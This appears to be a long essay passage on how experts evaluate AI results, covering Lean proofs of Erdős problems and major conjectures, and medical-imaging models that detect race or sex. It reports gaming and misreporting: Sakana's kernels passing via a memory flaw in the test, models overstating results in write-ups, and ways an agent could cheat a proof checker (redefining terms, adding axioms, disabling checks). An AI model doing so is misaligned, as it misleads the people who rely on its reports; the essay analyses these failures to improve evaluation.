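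Lean guarantees that an accepted proof establishes the theorem as stated. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the danger that remains, which is that the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and a natural way to write it in Lean would be:

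For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Someone would probably notice the mistake soon, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail. The mistake would be more dangerous in a contest that lets an AI system prove either a statement or its negation. A line of arithmetic would then "disprove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

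Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics can spot the stray zero, but other statements are much harder to read. In November 2026, a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic definitions, and he thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's code proved it. That is reasonable for a catalogue, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, as the stray zero does to Fermat's. A proof would be weaker evidence if a mistake in the definitions could make the theorem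 easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture, and would have to compare the two statements to find out that it doesn't.

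### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, who works in some of the same fields, began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

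*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia in December 2025 on the 700 problems that the website still listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language because little of the research literature exists in Lean and many of the problem statements are flawed if taken literally. An AI verifier then picked out the answers that might be right.

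| Stage | Who decided | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | Bloom's website | 700 |
| Potentially correct answers | AI verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | Mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | Mathematicians | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | Specialists inside and outside the team | 13 |

The other 137 of the 200 gradable answers were fundamentally flawed, even though the verifier had passed them. Another 12 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

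The team divided the grading because few people can judge such proofs and each one takes a long time to grade. Most of the first-round graders were mathematicians without expertise in the problem's field. They worked quickly, at the risk of some mistakes, and narrowed the proofs to 27 candidates. A smaller group of specialists then examined these closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

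Only 27 answers got that far, so the first graders must have set aside at least 36 of the 63 technically correct ones. They could presumably spot these because many were trivial solutions that plainly missed the point. So a mathematician from another field can catch some answers to the wrong question, as well as many wrong proofs.

In all, 50 answers were technically correct but meaningless, mostly because mathematicians use some terms in more than one way. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to either of two ways of combining sequences. Bloom's website explains which conventions it follows, but nobody had given Aletheia these explanations, so it often used another valid meaning. In other cases, an omission or error in the problem's statement, either on the website or in Erdős's original, made the problem too easy.

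The specialists spent more effort finding out whether a problem was the intended one, and whether somebody had already solved it, than checking the proofs. Before this last investigation, they counted substantially more than 13 meaningful answers and, at one point, nine apparently new solutions. The final counts were 13 and five. The other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those solutions there and had apparently rediscovered the other three itself. Three of the five new solutions answered only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper.

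An evaluator who could follow every proof but didn't know the problems' history would have counted 63 successes, nearly five times the correct number. A formal check would have produced the same wrong count, because it also takes the statement as given.

### An easier version and a missing condition

A few days before DeepMind's experiment, Aristotle, a system built by the startup Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's forum whether this was a big deal, Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement, and that the next thing to check was whether the literature already contained a solution.

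Bloom answered later that morning that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier one. Its proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in print, though Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. Bloom also pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody tries to solve it, and that he himself had put this one on the website and moved on.

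The proof's shortness suggested that something was wrong, and Buzzard had also remarked on it. But it took someone who knew the 1996 paper to say what the proof had missed.

Erdős Problem 75 had no such clue. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point so that no two joined points share a colour. Erdős asked for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than the infinity of whole numbers. For every ε > 0 and all large enough n, every finite piece of the graph with n points must also contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

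Aletheia found a theorem, published by Chris Lambie-Hanson in 2020, that supplies a suitable graph. The theorem lets one choose how fast the pieces must grow as they need more colours. With Aletheia's choice, any piece that needs k colours, where k is at least 3, has at least this many points:

n ≥ 2^(2^(k−3))

Taking logarithms twice shows that a piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. A piece with 65,536 points therefore needs at most seven, so at least one colour must cover 9,363 points or more, and no line joins two points of the same colour. As n grows, n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for any ε, which answers the question.

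Every step of this argument is valid, but the question was misstated. Erdős had stated it correctly in two papers and incorrectly in a third, and Bloom's website had accurately copied the incorrect version. Feng and colleagues give the missing condition for a stronger form of the problem: the graph must have only ℵ₁ points as well as needing ℵ₁ colours. Without that condition, a much larger graph will do.

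The DeepMind team learned of the mistake from outside experts, whom Feng and colleagues do not name. The team's own mathematicians had rightly accepted the solution as a correct answer to a non-trivial problem, so even repeated careful reading of the proof might not have revealed the mistake.

### Loopholes and misreadings

Neither story gives reason to think that the AI system was cheating, since both systems answered the question as written. A system exploits a loophole when it passes because the check doesn't enforce a clear requirement. It misreads a problem when it follows a sensible interpretation of the wording that the author didn't intend.

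Even experts may not be able to choose between interpretations of a problem. Another DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four problems that this work unambiguously settled. Problem 741 asks about the density of a set of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, and mathematicians define density in several ways. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for a second, and the claim remains open for a third. Since the problem never specified a definition, it would be odd to accuse the agent of taking a shortcut.

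In formal mathematics, an agent could exploit a loophole by redefining a word in the theorem to make it trivial, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, or turning off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against all of these in a contest with 68 open conjectures. Their checking program, Comparator, holds a trusted copy of each statement and rejects any submission that proves something even slightly different. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again on a machine the agent cannot reach.

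No mathematician has to watch this happen, but mathematicians had to prepare the trusted copies. Contributors to an open library had already written 50 of the 68 statements, and Bloom chose which version to use when a statement had several. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom read each one to make sure it matched the original problem.

The kernel itself may also contain a loophole. Breitner, a Lean developer, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that there was a short spike that year in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, at a time when AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent would quietly exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky, but had not yet seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked.

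Misreadings and loopholes differ in what would have prevented the failure. Aletheia would probably have avoided many of its misreadings if it had received the website's definitions. Better instructions may do little about a loophole, because the requirement was already clear, so somebody has to repair the check. Neither kind of result counts, because its validity depends on the evaluator's intent, as NIST argues about cheating by agents. But the evaluator needs different knowledge to notice each kind. Bloom recognised a misreading because he knew what Erdős had written. Finding a loophole takes knowledge of how the check works, which a programmer may have even when a mathematician does not.

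### Graphics programs that were too fast

Programmers found such a loophole in February 2025, after the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels, which here means small programs that run on graphics chips. Language models proposed the kernels, and an evolutionary search kept the best ones and varied them further. A test program compared each kernel's output with that of a standard version and timed both. Sakana reported that many kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard version.

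Sakana had published the kernels, so anybody could run them. A programmer who posts on X as main_horse tested one with a supposed 150-fold speed-up and found that it was about three times slower than the standard version. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in another post that Sakana should have been suspicious for two reasons. The kernel was very simple matrix multiplication code, which has no chance of beating Nvidia's own library, because expert programmers have tuned that library for years. Sakana had also timed the kernel twice and got wildly different results.

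Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat. In some cases, a flaw in how the test program handled memory had let kernels avoid the check for correct output. The test program first computed the right answer with the standard version, and a faulty kernel could apparently reuse memory that still held that answer. The kernel would then seem to have finished a long calculation almost instantly.

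The system need not have intended any of this. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so it will keep a kernel that benefits from a flaw in the test and derive new kernels from it.

Beyer's first reason depends on domain expertise. Someone who had never programmed a graphics chip would not know how fast matrix multiplication can be and might have taken the 150-fold speed-up for a breakthrough. The second reason requires no expertise, because two measurements of the same program should roughly agree. Sakana's engineers had the conflicting timings and published the result anyway. They presumably also knew a good deal about graphics chips, so the knowledge that exposed the shortcut was probably available inside the company before anyone outside used it.

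The case was also relatively easy because experts know a chip's limits, so a speed-up can be implausibly large. Most proofs can't be implausible in the same way, although a very short proof of a problem that has supposedly gone unsolved for decades comes close.

### Research results without a checker

Most research has no kernel to check its logic and no known limit to compare its results with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. An engineer who checked only whether the agents could build and run the experiments would have been impressed.

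The original authors are about the best evaluators for such a test, since they know their question and have thought about how to answer it, but they may also favor their own approach. The study shows that competent engineering does not guarantee a result that specialists will accept, but two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail in this way.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a test with a clearer standard in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two models that had not seen the human method failed, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but they overstated their results in their write-ups.

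Anyone can see, without understanding the method, that 2% is a poor result, but noticing the overstatement required having a human result to compare with and measuring the gain instead of relying on the write-up. When an agent works on a question that nobody has answered, there is no human result to compare with, so an evaluator needs knowledge of the field to judge whether a small gain is disappointing or the best anyone could have achieved.

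Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they can invent something. The DeepMind team had the same difficulty with the Erdős problems, where a correct solution might have come from a paper in the training data.

### Machine-checked proofs of major conjectures

In May 2026, months after DeepMind's experiment, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper and confirmed its importance. Since then, formal checking has taken over more of the work of verifying proofs.

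In September an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard, who was formalising a more modern proof of the same theorem, congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), also on Xena. Anthropic had earlier asked him to look at the code, but his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until he could compile it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The same month, OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with a full version in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, released three results of his own and held back another because its Lean verification had not finished.

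On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

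The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof was certified a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

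Hardly any of this required understanding the argument. The work that did require number theory came earlier. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. This is a strong defence against the problems that spoiled so many of the Erdős solutions, but only where specialists have agreed on a statement in advance. The certificate also covers only what the statement covers. According to Torres, Alpöge had announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions, but the certificate issued the next day was for the original hypothesis.

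### What specialists still have to judge

Specialists no longer need to check the steps of a formal proof, but they still have to write or approve the statements. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that modern research uses, so the statements most in need of review are often the longest. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven mathematicians welcome a large effort to formalize mathematics in Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

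Evaluators also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters. Feng and colleagues emphasise that formal verification helps with neither. Many people who now use AI to attack open problems can't make these judgements, or even check an informal proof. Bloom told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages whose proofs an AI model had written and then checked, and which no human had read or ever would. Liam Price, a successful hobbyist, admits that he can't verify the solutions he obtains. His collaborator Kevin Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

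Explaining a correct proof is a further task. In Adamczewski and Bloom's contest, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures on a budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none. It resolved three more in further attempts with a larger budget. One of these was the first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős had posed by 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if all the set's subsets must have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

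Lean leaves no reasonable doubt that this is true. But Adamczewski and Bloom write that the contest's proofs "have not yet been properly 'digested'". While trying to understand this one, Bloom found that he could restate it more naturally in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). The model also disproved another conjecture six times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, but they call that judgement subtle and subjective and expect a proper opinion to take time.

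## Signals that no human expert can recognise

A proof checker can verify an argument that nobody has yet understood. Medicine has no such checker, although some models can infer things from medical images that no doctor can. If a doctor does not recognise what such a model relies on, that is very little evidence about whether the model is sound.

### Two ways for an expert to be wrong

Suppose that an expert "recognises" a feature if they can see it and find it medically meaningful, and that a feature is "valid" if it serves the model's purpose. There are then four possibilities:

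| | The feature is valid | The feature is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The expert recognises it | Rightly accepted: an irregular pigment network in a melanoma | **Wrongly accepted**: the overall size of the optic disc in a test for glaucoma |
| The expert does not recognise it | **Wrongly rejected**: a real sign of disease that no textbook describes | Rightly rejected: a shade of grey that comes from the scanner's settings |

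A saliency map can easily lead an expert to mistake a shortcut for a real sign of disease. An eye doctor who saw the optic disc light up would probably be reassured, because doctors look there for glaucoma, but the map would not show that the model was responding only to the disc's size. Experts can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real sign as a shortcut. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* gives a reason for this, which is that current dogma can keep experts from thinking of new signs of disease.

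An expert's doubts about a feature are more reliable when the expert is good at the task. For example, an expert shown 100 valid features and 100 shortcuts might recognise 90 of the valid features and 20 of the shortcuts. Of the 90 features left unrecognised, 80 would be shortcuts, so the expert's doubts would usually be justified. An expert who cannot do the task would recognise none of the 200. Half of the unrecognised features would then be valid, the same share as in the full set, so this expert's doubts would not help to identify shortcuts.

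### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race. On the same ranking measure as before, where 0.5 is guessing, the networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. The scores held up at other hospitals, so the networks were not simply relying on the habits of one radiology department.

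The team, which included Oakden-Rayner, then searched for the cue. They tested some possible cues by trying to predict race from each one alone, and others by removing them from the image.

| Suspected cue | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
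| Age, sex, disease and build combined | Predict race from all of them | 0.65 at best |
| Dense bone | Dim the brightest parts of chest X-rays | About 0.95 for Black patients |

They could not trace the cue to one part of the image either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports results for chest X-rays cut into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the score at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 if it came from the top row, but only 0.60 if it was the middle square of the bottom row. Some networks also did well on images that the team had filtered down to such fine detail that the radiologists could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

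Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information about race lies in an X-ray's shades of grey rather than in its shapes. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), they found that a count of how many pixels have each shade is enough to identify race, even though it discards all the anatomy. That explains why the cue seemed to be everywhere, but not where it comes from, because both a patient's body and a machine's settings can change the shades.

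Several findings suggest that the signals of race in X-rays may come from the machine and the people operating it. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way an X-ray is taken influences how a model recognises race. Mitigating this influence reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a program that describes the differences between two sets of X-rays in words. Its developers trained a classifier to predict race on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients, and compared images that the classifier was more than 95% sure came from White or Asian patients. The differences mostly concerned procedure and context rather than anatomy, and the paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction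 of race.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. To show that a model relies on a difference between two sets of images, someone has to change that difference and see whether the model's answer changes. Gichoya and colleagues also had evidence against the conclusion. In two of their collections, all the patients were X-rayed in the same places and by the same processes, and networks trained on images from a single type of equipment still recognised race.

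Whether the signal comes from the patient's body may depend on the kind of scan. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR* (2024), networks predicted race very accurately from MRI scans of the heart. They relied mostly on areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artefacts that are not part of the body.

### Knowing race and using it

A model for diagnosing disease might use a patient's race as a shortcut. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network they had trained only to find disease on chest X-rays, then trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal representation. The new layer scored 0.86 for Black patients, so the network had learned information about race without being trained to.

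*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* points out that a model that can identify race does not necessarily exploit it. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the images. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology.

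An evaluator who can't see race in an X-ray can still detect this kind of harm by recording patients' race and comparing the model's errors between groups. But somebody has to think of checking race first, which is an obvious choice because of its history. A model could equally well sort patients by some property that has no name, and the hospital's records would then have no column for evaluators to compare.

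### Sex in photographs of the retina

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a less contentious example. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs any better than chance. One model trained on about 1.8 million photographs scored 0.97.

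*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 for a model built with software that requires no programming. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from the original collection and 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. Some of its success may therefore have depended on the original collection, but most of it carried over to the other photographs.

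Researchers first looked for the cue with saliency maps, which highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels but did not show what about them mattered. Others started from features doctors can already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of these, such as the paths of the vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour around it, scored 0.78 in young adults, well below the networks' 0.97. Women's discs, for instance, were more oval. These differences are real, but nobody knows whether the networks use them. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still calls the features behind the prediction elusive.

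### How much of the score a known cue explains

A study of skin photographs offers a way to measure such a gap. Researchers trained networks to predict a patient's sex from 45,924 close-ups taken with a dermatoscope, and tested them on 23,461 from other hospitals. The networks scored 0.78. The photographs rarely show body parts that would reveal the patient's sex, so the researchers wondered whether the networks had found "AI-specific signals", meaning features that only a machine can detect.

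The researchers first sorted the test images into 20 clusters by general appearance. They then picked the cluster in which the network predicted the most men and the one in which it predicted the most women, looked through 100 images from each, and found that the difference was hair. GPT-4V gave the same answer when they asked it to compare the two clusters.

An obvious cue can hide others, so the team removed hair as a cue and repeated the analysis. They labelled 1,000 images by hand for visible hair and trained a classifier to label the rest. They then retrained the network on a new set in which equally many men and women had visible hair. This time the clusters differed in the small stickers that doctors put on the skin to mark a spot. The type of sticker varies between hospitals, and the share of men among the patients may vary too.

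The team also generated 1,000 pairs of counterfactual images, each with one version that the network classified as male and one that it classified as female. They kept only differences that appeared in several pairs and always in the same direction, and a dermatologist confirmed them. Including the patient's age, the team had seven suspected signals: age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel.

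A list of suspects does not say how much each one matters. For that the team introduced "removal via balancing", which leaves the images and the network alone and changes how much each test image counts. An image from a patient of sex y with cue a gets the weight

w = 1 / P(y | a)

where P(y | a) is the share of patients with that cue who are of that sex. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have visible hair. Of the 80 hairy images, 75% show men, so each of those counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 images, and each hairy image of a woman counts as 4. The 60 men now count as 80 and so do the 20 women. In the same way, the 40 men and 80 women without hair each come to count as 120. Hair no longer says anything about sex in the weighted data. A network that looked only at hair would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, while one that ignored hair and anything associated with it should keep its score.

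The share of the performance that a cue explains is then

(S − S′) / (S − 0.5)

where S is the score on the original test data and S′ the score after balancing. Hair alone explained about 37% of the performance, and all seven cues together explained about 44%. In other words, balancing all seven would lower the score from 0.78 to about 0.66.

Much of what looked like a signal only the model could detect was body hair, which anyone can see and which differs between men and women. People without dermatology training could recognise it, but they needed a way to find out where to look. Age, redness and rulers contributed less. They match no known biological difference between the sexes and may be specific to these data.

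The team acknowledges that the method cannot separate two cues that always occur together. Balancing one also balances the other, so some of the 37% attributed to hair may belong to something that accompanies it, such as the part of the body in the picture. The result also depends on the test data. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images contained any, so the test would have missed a network's reliance on them. The unexplained 56% may consist of ordinary cues that nobody thought to list, so it does not prove that the network used a signal humans cannot see.

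The same study shows how a harmless-looking ability can make diagnosis less reliable. The team trained networks to recognise melanoma on data that linked the disease to one sex, then reversed the link in the test data. Strengthening the link improved the networks' performance on familiar data but worsened it on the reversed data. When the odds of melanoma differed by a factor of two between the sexes, the score fell by 6%. The corresponding ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185 across the real sources of the photographs, so links of that size, and reversals of them, occur naturally.

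### Teaching doctors to see what a model sees

If a model has found a real signal that experts do not know, they may be able to learn it once somebody isolates it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a method that generates images in which one attribute changes at a time. A panel of technical, medical and social experts then examined the changes and found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed.

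Delavari and colleagues continued the process through to a test on people. They trained a network to tell male from female retinas using only a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. It scored 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another, far below the best models. They then examined saliency maps and photographs that a program had altered to raise the network's "male" or "female" score. The "male" versions had extra vessels and a sharper optic disc.

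It is easy to read too much into pictures like these, so Delavari and colleagues used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote 14 specific hypotheses, such as "the blood vessels have more branches in males", and measured each feature in 100 photographs new to the network. Nine hypotheses were tested again on 400 more photographs, and five passed. Male retinas had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, vessels covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

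Without the second test, a team would have greatly overstated one effect and reported several others that did not exist. In the first 100 photographs, the men had on average 50 more vessel branches than the women (379 against 329). In the next 400, the difference was 16.

Finally, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs looked at 100 pairs, each with one male and one female retina, and tried to pick the male. They repeated the test after about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation of the new features and 50 practice pairs that showed the right answer.

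| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, before or after training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, a skill that is notoriously difficult mainly because the relevant feature is hard to find. Novices learned it quickly once they were told which feature to look at.

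The percentages can be compared with the networks' scores, because the ranking measure is also the chance of picking the male from a random pair. People therefore ended up at about 0.66, close to the small network that had inspired the hypotheses. This does not establish, as Delavari and colleagues suggest, that people had absorbed what could be learned from that network. The researchers confirmed that the features differ between men and women, but did not change the features to see whether the network's answer changed, so the network may rely on something else. They also had no group that practised on the 50 pairs without hearing about the features, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. A score of 0.66 also leaves most of what the 0.97 model can do unexplained.

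### Chess ideas for grandmasters

Chess grandmasters have spent their lives on the task at which the machine beats them, whereas ophthalmologists have never had a reason to study how retinas differ by sex. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, new concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

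The team looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal representation, the long list of numbers that its network computes from a position. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. A concept, for this purpose, is a direction v in the space of those numbers that separates the preferred continuation from a weaker one at every step t. In simplified notation:

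v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) is the list of numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is the list for the weaker one. Among the directions that satisfy this condition, the method favours those that use few of the numbers.

Most directions found this way were not useful for teaching. To filter them, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The team then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

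Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
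| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, which allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster missed all of the first four puzzles on this concept but solved two of the four new ones.

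Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and four players are too few for it to be more than that. It had no comparison group that tried the second set of puzzles without the lesson. The grandmasters may also simply have learned to expect strange moves, which would help with any puzzle of this kind, although top players look for such moves anyway. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned that move but decided against it, so apparently they could recognise an idea without trusting it.

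Chess also lacks the difficulty that matters most in medicine, which is telling whether a signal is a shortcut. The rules of chess decide who has won, and AlphaZero wins, so its ideas are known to work before anybody understands them. A medical signal can predict the label without being a sign of the disease. The data science students who learned to spot chest drains would have become better at picking out the patients labelled with a collapsed lung, but the drain would still have been a shortcut. Teaching a signal to people shows that they can see it and that it predicts the label in those images. Once they can see it, they can also ask where it comes from and check whether it holds at another hospital, which they could not do while it was only a number inside a network.

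This process has produced few discoveries so far. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reviews methods that search retinal images for anything unusual without being told what to find. The methods can rediscover known signs of disease, especially ones with strong contrast and clear outlines, but finding new signs is still a hope.

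### Trusting results without understanding them

Perhaps nobody needs to understand the signal, because doctors could test whether new patients do better when the model is used. In a prospective trial, researchers choose the model and the measure of success in advance, then follow patients over time. If they also randomly assign patients to care with or without the model, a difference in outcomes is evidence about the model, whatever signal it relies on.

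Doctors have good reasons to prefer this to a plausible explanation. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives examples. Surgeons long favoured removing as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it did not. Doctors gave patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats after repeated heart attacks, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. In both cases experts accepted a treatment because its mechanism looked familiar, which is the error in the top right corner of the first table.

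Philosophers disagree about whether results are enough to justify relying on AI in science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that existing accounts of why people can rely on science require trust between scientists, and that no satisfactory account covers science based on AI. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that such trust does not require full transparency. A trial can supply part of the missing basis for trust, because its organisers can take responsibility for the result even if nobody can do so for the model's reasons.

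Good trials are still more common for some kinds of medical AI than for others. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) reports prospective evidence from several centres for automatic diabetic retinopathy screening, but notes that many models for reading OCT scans (cross-sectional images of the retina's layers) lack evidence of the same depth. It predicts that those models will prove useful first where image quality and referral rules are already standardised. Starting there is sensible, but a shortcut tied to the equipment or routine is least likely to fail in those settings.

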